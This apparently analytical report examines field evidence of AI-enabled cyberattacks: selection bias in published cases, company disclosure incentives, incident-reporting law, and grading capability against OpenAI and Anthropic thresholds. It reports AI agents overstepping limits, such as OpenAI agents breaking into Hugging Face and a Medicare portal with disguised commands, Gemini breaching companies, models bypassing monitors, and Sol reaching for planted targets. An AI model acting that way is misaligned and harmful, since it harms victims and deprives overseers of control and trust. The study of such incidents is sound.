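AI companies can recognise the use of their own models, so the published record over-represents attacks that used them. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign against US medical facilities by UNC6508, a group that Google links to China. The group ran a local model on hijacked cloud machines, where no AI company could monitor its prompts. Investigators found the model, but an attacker who wiped the machines might have left only ordinary signs of a break-in.

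Attacks that are more autonomous could also run without an AI provider. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available local models powered a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and adapted its strategy to each device. This was a laboratory demonstration, but criminals who released such a worm would not need an account with any AI company. The number of published cases involving Claude or ChatGPT therefore can't show whether attackers prefer those models to ones they can run themselves.

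Investigators can also attribute attacks to AI when it played no important part. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, evidence that an attacker used AI is almost no help in working out which steps the AI performed. An investigator who assumes this may also be too quick to credit AI with a fast attack that relied on ordinary scripts.

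Public records of software flaws have a similar gap. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's view that these records undercount AI discoveries because entries in the CVE catalogue have no standard label for them. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this difference largely reflects where researchers point their AI agents, often at sensitive parts of a system, rather than AI being better than people at finding dangerous flaws.

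### Reasons to stay silent

Victims often have little to gain from publicity. None of the roughly 30 organisations that GTG-1002 targeted has publicly confirmed Anthropic's account. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed its breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A victim that discloses an attack first makes it much harder for the model's developer to stay silent.

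Embargoes hide the newest evidence, because researchers usually withhold details of a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. This is why Anthropic published only hashes for many of its findings. Every zero-day in Google's 2025 count had a fix by the time Charrier and colleagues published, so the count could not include flaws that attackers were still using in secret. Cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number, so those flaws may never enter the public catalogue. Embargoes are useful because attackers can act quickly once a flaw is disclosed. After an AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week.

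A company whose own model causes harm also has reasons to delay disclosing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Wanting to finish first is a plausible reason for the delay, since early findings are often wrong, but a delay also spares the company bad publicity.

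The legal risks are substantial. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and wants the court to make the company give up profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. The legal risk may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching 141,006 test runs, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose.

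### Reasons to publish something striking

Firms that sell security products benefit when attackers seem formidable, and firms that sell AI benefit when their models seem capable. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* describes attackers who use AI to turn software updates into exploits without human involvement, then recommends a Google defence product that includes its Gemini models. This doesn't make the finding false, but because Google sells both security products and AI, it has a reason to publish the case and describe it dramatically.

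Google had the opposite incentive when Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to disclose this publicly and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have needed time to investigate or help the victims. Still, the two cases illustrate how a company can be more eager to publicise attacks by other people's agents than attacks by its own.

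Both incentives can affect a single statement. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes OpenAI describing the Hugging Face break-in as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". With that description, OpenAI admitted a serious failure of containment and also advertised the models' ability. Outsiders therefore need to check which parts of a company's report it had reason to exaggerate and which it had reason to minimise.

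News coverage often removes the remaining qualifications. Google wrote that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws for the first time, but it had not shown that an exploit from the system got into any particular victim's network. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described the automation as an attack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, overstated the claim in the same way. A reader who relied on the headlines would conclude that AI had carried out a whole attack, which is a much stronger claim about its ability than Google's.

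### When successes are easier to see than failures

Selection distorts success rates even more than it distorts counts. Suppose attackers run 1,000 campaigns with AI and 100 succeed, a true rate of 10%. If the public hears about 20% of the successes and 1% of the failures, there will be 20 reports of success and nine of failure, an apparent success rate of about 69%.

The calculation is simpler in odds:

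apparent odds of success = true odds × (share of successes published ÷ share of failures published)

Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 20, so the apparent odds are 20 to 9. Only the ratio matters, so if the public heard of 1% of both successes and failures, the apparent rate would be correct on average, although it would be based on few reports.

Improvements also become harder to see. If the true success rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the apparent rate would rise only from 69% to 83%. A modest change in how often companies publish failures could hide that rise, or make one appear when the true rate hasn't changed.

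Selection can also distort comparisons. The gap between the Cairn success rates from NorForge (about 10%) and Palo Alto Networks (about 53%) could be due to selection or to differences in targets and counting. If successful attacks were ten times as likely as failures to enter Palo Alto Networks' sample, a true rate of 10% would appear as about 53%. There is no evidence that the sample was that selective, but an outsider would need to know how attacks entered each sample to rule out this explanation.

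### Claims that survive

Selection weakens a claim much less when the claim is only that something has happened at least once. If agents broke into a university through a previously unknown flaw, that remains true however many similar attacks or failed attempts the public never heard about. Such a case also shows that the ability existed by the date of the attack. The first known case may not have been the first to occur, because earlier cases may be undetected or undisclosed. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed a break-in by its model that had happened in January.

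Investigators' errors can undermine claims that AI agents have carried out intrusions. Suppose investigators examine 10,000 intrusions, none of them run by AI, and wrongly attribute one in a thousand to an AI agent. They will produce about ten false reports, which are more likely to be published than the 9,990 correct conclusions because they are more striking. A small error rate can therefore produce several convincing but false stories a year.

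Session logs, a flaw that others can reproduce, or matching records from the victim and the AI company make such errors much less likely. The MONAI Label and Hugging Face cases have this kind of evidence. Claims based on the speed of an attack or the style of its code are more prone to error, because an investigator who examines enough fast attacks will eventually find one that looks automated. The likelihood ratio for such a claim should reflect how many cases people examined before finding the one reported.

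### Google's count of exploited zero-days

Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a fix was public, even if the vendor already knew about it. It recorded 90 such flaws in 2025, an average of about eight a month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) extended the count to August 2026, when it reached 22.

ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* gives an average of 11 zero-days a month from January to August. Otto compares the August figure with this average as if it covered only the earlier months. The eight months had about 88 zero-days in all, and subtracting August's leaves about 66 for the first seven, or between nine and ten a month. The increase over 2025 was therefore small until August, which accounts for most of the apparent surge.

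Whether August's total is surprising depends on how many separate attacks it represents. If the true rate were 11 zero-days a month throughout and each appeared independently, a given month would have 22 or more about 0.2% of the time, and the chance of at least one such month in eight would be about 2%. But zero-days are not independent, because attackers often combine several in one attack. Charrier and colleagues note that some of these chains in 2025 used three or more, which inflated the count. If every attack used exactly three (an assumption made for illustration), the chance of at least one month in eight having 21 or more would be about 48%.

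Even a real increase would not prove that attackers were using AI to find zero-days. Defenders may have become better at noticing attacks, perhaps by using AI, or several software makers may have disclosed old attacks in the same month. Google warns that monthly counts of exploited flaws are small enough that disclosure schedules and bursts of attacks can affect them.

The wider figures suggest that attackers have mostly become faster at exploiting flaws that already have fixes. ITPro gives an average of 10.5 exploited flaws of all kinds a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. If these totals include the zero-days, the number of other exploited flaws rose from between two and three a month to about seven. This fits Google's suggestion that attackers may find it easier to use AI on flaws that already have fixes than to search for new ones, but the totals don't show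 which attackers used AI.

Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI could not yet find important zero-days on a large scale or that attackers were finding them and keeping them secret. He considered the second less likely because so many researchers were using AI to look for such flaws. The discoveries by Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber are now strong evidence against the first explanation as a claim about what AI can do. A third possibility is that attackers with capable models seldom need zero-days, because so many systems lack fixes for known flaws. Google's count can't show whether attackers are keeping zero-days secret or don't need them, because neither would raise the count.

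### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases that have usually been detected, attributed to AI and published. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, appears to list 34 reports about GTG-1002. One of them, EdTech Innovation Hub's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign using Claude Code* (2025), retells Anthropic's account without adding independent evidence. If the others do the same, the 34 reports provide no more evidence than one. The database groups them under a single incident, so a count of incidents includes the case only once.

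Grouping can't correct for an incomplete sample. A database that depends on news coverage will contain more incidents when journalists are more interested in AI, and more from companies that disclose their failures. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how often AI systems cause harm, and ranking companies by it could make the company that discloses the most look the most dangerous.

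The definition of an incident can change the count by orders of magnitude. *Rest assured* (Mother Jones, September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards, mostly in tests whose results were not public. OpenAI had recently disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour. In November, California's attorney general referred to 80 known incidents when suing OpenAI. These figures cover different companies, periods and kinds of behaviour, so they can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate, but they do show that the number of public cases is a poor indicator of the number that companies are examining.

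Databases are much more useful as indexes. A researcher can use one to find cases with good underlying evidence, then weigh that evidence directly.

### What the law requires companies to report

Compulsory reporting could make companies disclose embarrassing incidents that they might otherwise withhold. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A company could comply without stating how difficult the target was or how much the model helped, so readers might learn little about the model's ability from the report.

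The definition of a critical safety incident excludes much useful evidence. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reports that a California official said in August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold.

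A reporting threshold based on harm also makes failed attacks less likely to be reported than successful ones. An attack that the victim stops may show nearly as much ability as one that succeeds, but it is unlikely to cause reportable harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it also excludes near misses, which could warn of an ability before it harms anyone.

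For the fourth category, Arnold and Llerena argue that a company may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the incident qualifies, although reporting is meant to prompt such an investigation. When they wrote in July, public accounts did not say whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found disguised commands in the agents' records.

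From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. They define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as California, so the shorter deadline will make reports arrive sooner but won't cover more kinds of incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The code also states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to reduce the legal risk of disclosing incidents.

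There is some evidence that companies will report doubtful cases under this system. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a filing about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, an event that did not clearly meet the legal definition of a serious incident. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta write that the EU's AI Office considered that disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so a report can lead a regulator to demand more. But OpenAI was already under intense public scrutiny, and its behaviour is weak evidence of what a company would do about an incident nobody else had noticed.

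*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by companies, victims and government testers. Existing reporting duties did not reveal them. The brief recommends extending these duties to near misses and to incidents during training and testing. It also proposes trialling safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly. Safe harbours would directly address the incentive to stay silent, but there are no results yet from using them for AI incidents.

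The effect of California's reporting rules on the public record is also unknown. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary could help to estimate how many serious incidents companies report, but not how many they miss. Anonymised totals would also not let outsiders check whether a particular model had carried out the reported activity.

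The US federal government is considering a broader duty to disclose incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and began designing a process for reporting them. The accompanying security practices from three federal agencies are voluntary.

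None of these duties would reveal most attacks by criminals who run an open model on their own machines. Matias and Zhang therefore argue for independent incident reporting that extends beyond the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Logs, decoys and failures

Shared logs could correct errors in judging AI's role in an attack, as the matching records in the Hugging Face case suggest. GovAI wants more reliable ways to identify the agent behind an action, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Shared logs are less useful if the company selects what investigators may see. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. This does little to weaken the claim that agents broke into Hugging Face, but it prevents outsiders from estimating how often OpenAI's agents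 misbehaved beforehand.

Shared records would also let researchers estimate how many attacks everyone missed. Suppose an AI company records 40 attacks and a security firm records 25 in the same period, with five in both records (invented figures). The firm detected five of the company's 40, or one in eight. If it detects one in eight of all attacks, its 25 imply a total of about 200. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the two records are independent. If both organisations mainly catch careless attackers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

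Decoy systems help with both undetected attacks and victims who stay silent. Their owners can record every attack on them, including failed ones, and publish the results without embarrassment. If a company placed 500 decoys around the internet and AI agents attacked ten of them in a month, the monthly attack rate for machines of that kind would be 2%. Repeating this with the same number and type of decoys would also measure the trend much better than counting news reports.

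Amazon's decoys have already captured agents' memory, but traffic alone is less informative. TechRadar reports that GreyNoise, which monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, found a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in print-server software were disclosed. GreyNoise concluded only that the attacker had probably used AI. Decoys also miss spies who attack one chosen organisation, and an agent that breaks into a decoy might not be able to break into a well-defended company.

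Publishing failed attempts would do the most to correct success rates. The best records of failure, from Unit 42 and NorForge, exist because attackers left systems open. Companies have started to publish some less dramatic cases. Google said a China-linked group tried to build an automated hacking framework with Gemini but never got beyond attempts to build it. In September, OpenAI adopted a policy of favouring disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports.

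Even if a company publishes a few failed attacks, readers can't calculate a success rate from them, because the company may choose the most interesting failures. It could fix this without describing more cases if it stated how many attacks it detected, how many of those succeeded, and how it chose the ones it described. Readers could then calculate the success rate among detected attacks without guessing how much more often the company publishes successes than failures.

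## Grading how far a model exceeds a threshold

A real break-in by AI agents proves that they can break into systems, but not how capable they are. The same break-in could come from a model that can get into one neglected server in a thousand or from one that can get into most companies, and the two models need very different safeguards.

A capability threshold is little help in grading how far a model exceeds it, because it only separates models below it from models at or above it. OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical, and none above Critical. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical, so the rating can't show how far apart their hacking abilities are.

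### Six dimensions of a grade

A grade describes how much a model can do and under what conditions. It needs at least six dimensions, and a single success provides evidence about only some of them.

| Dimension | Question | What one well-documented success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness of the target | How good were the defences? | The model can beat defences at least this good |
| Novelty of the method | Were the flaw and the technique already known? | The model can produce at least this much that is new, if no person supplied it |
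| Human involvement | What did people decide, check or correct? | The model needs no more help than it had |
| Success per attempt | How many tries worked, out of how many? | Only that the rate is above zero |
| Cost | How much did all the tries cost, failures included? | Almost nothing, because the run that worked may have been lucky |
| Skill of the operator | How much did the person in charge know? | Someone this skilled can do it, but perhaps nobody less skilled |

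The limits shown in each case have to be read together. GTG-1002 got into large organisations with people approving the important steps, while the Cairn agents attacked a neglected research program with almost no human involvement. Neither case showed an unsupervised attack on a large organisation. Ranking one case above the other would depend on how much weight is given to the difficulty of the target and to the level of human involvement.

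The ability to find new flaws is easy to overrate. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a large fraction of real harm comes from public flaws that many users have not yet fixed. A model that can only exploit known flaws could therefore do more damage than one that finds new flaws at great expense.

Success per attempt covers both how often a model produces a working exploit and how often that exploit works when someone uses it. An attacker may get only one chance, so the second rate can matter more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the V8 engine for which the public exploits depended on luck, but Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

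### Three cases on the six dimensions

| Dimension | GTG-1002 | Zero-day in the Cairn attack | Mythos Preview's discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness of the target | Large companies and agencies, defences unknown | Low: a specialised program with little scrutiny | High for the software, but nobody was defending it, and remote attacks on Linux failed |
| Novelty of the method | Low: known techniques | Medium: a new flaw of an old type | High: thousands of new flaws, some in original combinations |
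| Human involvement | Medium: people approved key steps and checked results | Low: a goal and a list of addresses | Very low: one prompt for almost every flaw |
| Success per attempt | Unknown: a handful of about 30 targets, number of tries not published | Unknown: one success and at least two long failures | Partly known: for example, ten complete takeovers in about 7,000 runs |
| Cost | Unknown | Unknown | Partly known: under $20,000 for the OpenBSD search, apparently without staff |
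| Skill of the operator | High | Unknown | Mostly high; some users had no security training, but their failure rate is unknown |

The table is missing success per attempt and cost for both attacks, because working out either figure requires a count of failures. Anthropic could fill in more of the last column because it ran the searches itself.

Carlini and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to grading models than most do. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and rated the worst crash it caused from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Claude Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs. If the two models had been equally able, all ten level 5 results would have come from the same model in only about 1 in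 500 such comparisons.

The rate of one takeover in 700 runs is useful for comparing models on the same programs and for estimating the cost of a broad search. It would be a bad estimate of Mythos Preview's chance of taking over a program known to be vulnerable, because many of the entry points in those runs may contain no flaw that anyone could exploit.

A model can also succeed many times with a narrow ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a Firefox test with 250 trials, in which almost every successful run used the same two flaws, even when the model began from a different crash. Across this test and a second version without those two flaws, Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. If the 181 working exploits Anthropic reported came from these 250 trials, the success rate was 72%, which is high reliability on very few flaws. Breadth isn't one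 of the six dimensions because it can only be judged across a set of cases.

### The wording of High and Critical

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and they depend heavily on breadth. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". This includes automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

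A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The table quotes OpenAI's published wording of both conditions in order, divided by what each phrase requires.

| Condition | Wording | Can one incident show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" | Yes |
| 1 | "of all severity levels" | No, because it takes several flaws |
| 1 | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | No, because one incident usually involves one or a few systems |
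| 1 | "without human intervention" | Yes, if the logs survive |
| 2 | The model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | Yes, for one strategy |
| 2 | "against hardened targets" | Only for the target in question |
| 2 | "given only a high level desired goal" | Yes, if the instructions survive |

Neither condition accounts for success per attempt, cost or the operator's skill. A model could be Critical even if each exploit took a thousand tries and a million dollars. A cheap, reliable model could not qualify if it attacked only ordinary companies. The High threshold comes closer to covering cost, because bottlenecks to scaling are often shortages of money or skilled labour.

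It is hard to show that a model can break into "many" hardened critical systems, even when evaluators pick the systems at random. If the model broke into the only one they tried, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it can break into at least 5% of such systems. Two successes out of two would raise that minimum to 22%, and five out of five would raise it to 55%. Real attackers choose systems they expect to beat, so one break-in is evidence about that system and those much like it.

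### How Astra came to be rated Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

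This did not mean that Astra had reached the threshold, but OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every agent that ran on the model. On 1 September it declared that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards.

The best-known evidence is Astra's score of 100% on *ExploitBench*, a test built from 41 known flaws in V8. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if one succeeds completely. The score therefore shows that Astra succeeded at least once on every flaw, but not how often. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of only 41% would still produce a perfect score one time in 20. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten long attack scenarios, but its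 average success rate was 59%.

OpenAI also suspects that memory inflated the perfect score. In one attempt, Astra failed to exploit a flaw before it recalled a different one. Mythos Preview had written its unusually reliable exploit for the flaw that Astra failed to exploit, so a perfect score can hide a weaker performance, at least in that attempt.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks. These are better evidence for the rating than the perfect score, because Astra could not have remembered them. But both came from a test of a single engine, so they add little evidence that Astra can attack a wide range of software.

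Three other sets of results cover more kinds of software:

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, all but one with unknown flaws | Astra succeeded on ten, Sol on one | OpenAI normally surrounds such software with further layers of defence |
| A browser and an operating system, with experts supervising | Astra broke out of the browser and took full control of the operating system | The operating-system attack began with an ordinary user's access |
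| Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Astra solved 86, Sol 34 | No attack succeeded on a fully hardened target |

The supervised tests match the threshold's wording most closely. The experts could intervene for safety and check results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Its first browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The operating-system attack took less than 12 hours.

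Two successes out of two would exclude shares below 22% if OpenAI had picked the targets at random, but it doesn't claim that it did. Irregular's result also raises doubt about how OpenAI used the word "hardened". Astra's seven failures in the top grade are only weak support for that doubt, because they are consistent with a true success rate of up to 35%. Irregular may also have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened" than OpenAI did for "hardened", or given the model less time.

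The evidence for unknown flaws and for little human help is strong, and Astra succeeded against many kinds of software. The evidence that this software counts as "hardened critical systems" is weaker, since a laboratory copy of a browser is not an operating bank or power grid. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range supports the second condition, but the range was a single network without active defenders. The rating is reasonable, especially because OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, but a strict reader could still argue that neither condition had been fully demonstrated by September.

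OpenAI's published evidence for the rating came from tests, some on real software, and included no attack on an outside organisation. OpenAI still described Sol as High after the model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The company responded to the break-in by strengthening its safeguards, and it paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring.

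### Anthropic's policy and the restriction on Mythos Preview

In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had reduced its reliance on thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, because they had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the relevant safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for other companies and governments to act.

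Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, keeps four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. For each, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is under control, instead of following a fixed list of safeguards. It also requires a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering test results and, where appropriate, other evidence, which can include field reports.

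Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives its results in words. For example, it rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". These ratings allow for degrees, but they measure the risk that remains after safeguards, not the model's ability, so a much more capable model with better safeguards could receive the same ratings. They are also hard to check, because two readers may attach very different probabilities to "very low".

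None of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking, and Anthropic's notes on the next three versions, up to late May, do not mention adding one. The policy therefore did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, as the company confirmed in a footnote to the system card.

In the main text of the card, Anthropic writes that it limited access "based on these findings", referring to tests in which the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Cheng and colleagues more specifically call the model's ability to write exploits "one of our primary motivations" and say that its ability to combine exploits into complete attacks worried them most. No public test of exploit writing was hard enough at the time to measure this.

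According to Anthropic, discoveries in real software were central to its decision, and a formal threshold played no part. Its own researchers made these discoveries on isolated machines, so they were not cases of misuse by customers. The phrase "one of our primary motivations" implies that there were others, and a company's explanation of its own decision may omit some of its reasons.

The card also reports that, in a test by outside partners, an early version of Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic restricted the model without waiting for it to succeed against the best defences.

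In these two cases, the formal rating did not determine who got access. OpenAI released a model it had rated Critical, while Anthropic withheld one that had no hacking rating. Anthropic later released a stronger model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use with hacking and biology blocked, and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. To choose between such options, a company has to consider what different users could do with the model. A grade that includes operator skill and human involvement is more useful for this than a yes or no.

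### When the model is unknown

Published accounts of the Cairn zero-day do not name the model that found it, so the grade applies to the model, harness and operator together.

A developer can often draw a stronger conclusion than its uncertainty suggests. Suppose investigators think that the attackers used one of three models, with these invented probabilities:

| Model | Probability that attackers used it | Minimum probability that it has the ability |
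|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 50% | 50% |
| Middle | 30% | 80% |
| Strongest | 20% | 100% |

If a stronger model can do whatever a weaker one can, then the strongest model has any ability that attackers got from a model, whichever one they used. The strongest model's developer should count that ability as shown, even though its model probably wasn't involved. The assumption is safe only when the gap in capability between the models is large. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6 on *ExploitGym*.

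A developer that isn't sure and wants to test its own model on a copy of the target should do so soon, because details of the flaw are now public and later models may learn them in training.

### The objection that field evidence comes too late

Evidence of real attacks with a model normally arrives too late to inform the decision to release it. This objection to relying on such evidence is close to decisive for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take the model back. The objection is weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, because the company can still tighten safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model.

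Developers can also get some evidence from real software before release. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February and announced the restriction six weeks later. OpenAI knew before release about the two previously unknown V8 flaws that Astra found. Both developers had the evidence early because they looked for it.

Releasing a model in stages can produce more such evidence. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months. During that time, a small group of partners can show what the model does to real software before criminals have anything similar.

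Developers can also turn an attack that involved an old model into a test for a new one. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This test measures willingness, but developers can build tests of ability in the same way.

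The objection is still strong when the goal is to estimate how capable the newest model is. Anthropic complained that thorough studies of biological risk finish only after more powerful models are available, and investigations of attacks have the same problem. By the time a field report appears, its grade is usually a lower bound on the newest models' capability, which may be much higher.

### Using a grade in a risk model

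A simple risk model multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds:

expected break-ins = attempts × success per attempt

Suppose an analyst expects skilled attackers to make 200 attempts a year against ordinary companies and succeed in 5% of them, and unskilled attackers to make 800 attempts and succeed in 1%. The analyst gives each success rate the same weight as 40 observed attempts. A security firm then recovers a complete record of 40 attacks on such companies by skilled operators using AI agents, eight of which succeeded. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that other skilled attackers can use the same agents.

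For skilled attackers, the earlier estimate is worth two successes in 40 attempts. Adding eight in 40 gives ten in 80, or 12.5%.

| Attackers | Attempts per year | Success rate before | Success rate after | Break-ins before | Break-ins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 200 | 5% | 12.5% | 10 | 25 |
| Unskilled | 800 | 1% | 1% | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 18 | 33 |

The success rate for unskilled attackers stays the same because none took part. If the operators had been unskilled, the same eight successes would have raised that rate to 10.5%, or 84 break-ins a year. Skilled attackers could presumably do at least as well with the same agents, so their rate would still rise to 12.5%, as before, bringing the total to 109 break-ins a year. The total is 33 or 109 depending only on the operators' skill, so an "unknown" in the grade's row for operator skill can matter more than any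 other detail of the attack.

The number of attempts stays at 1,000 in both versions because the record shows how often certain attackers succeeded, not how many others will try. An analyst who was alarmed by the report and also doubled the number of attempts would estimate 66 break-ins instead of 33, with no evidence for the extra 33.

Cheaper and easier attacks may well attract more attackers, but showing this requires separate evidence of what people do, such as the monthly rate of attacks on a fixed set of decoy servers. If that rate doubled, the analyst should double the estimated number of attempts and leave the success rates unchanged.

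## Evidence from biology, fraud and influence operations

Most field evidence about dangerous AI capabilities comes from hacking because it has three features that other kinds of misuse lack. People attempt it constantly; one criminal group ran more than 1,100 attack projects with Cairn alone. Success shows quickly, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Finding a software flaw in order to fix it also takes nearly the same skill as an attack, so harmless discoveries are evidence of what an attack could do.

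| | Hacking | Biology | Fraud and influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people attempt misuse | Constantly | Very rarely, as far as anyone knows | Constantly |
| How soon success shows | Often within hours | After weeks of laboratory work, or when people fall ill | Quickly for payments and published articles, hardly ever for changed opinions |
| Whether harmless work shows the same skill | Mostly | Only for some steps | Yes, but many people have the skill without AI |
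| What is hardest to establish | How often attacks succeed | Whether knowledge or a design would lead to a working weapon | How much AI added |

### Why nobody can wait for a biological attack

A biological attack could kill so many people that it would be far too late to wait for one as proof that AI can help carry it out. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that AI lacks this ability. After three years without an attack, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one attack a year, which no government would consider safe.

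Tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in some AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

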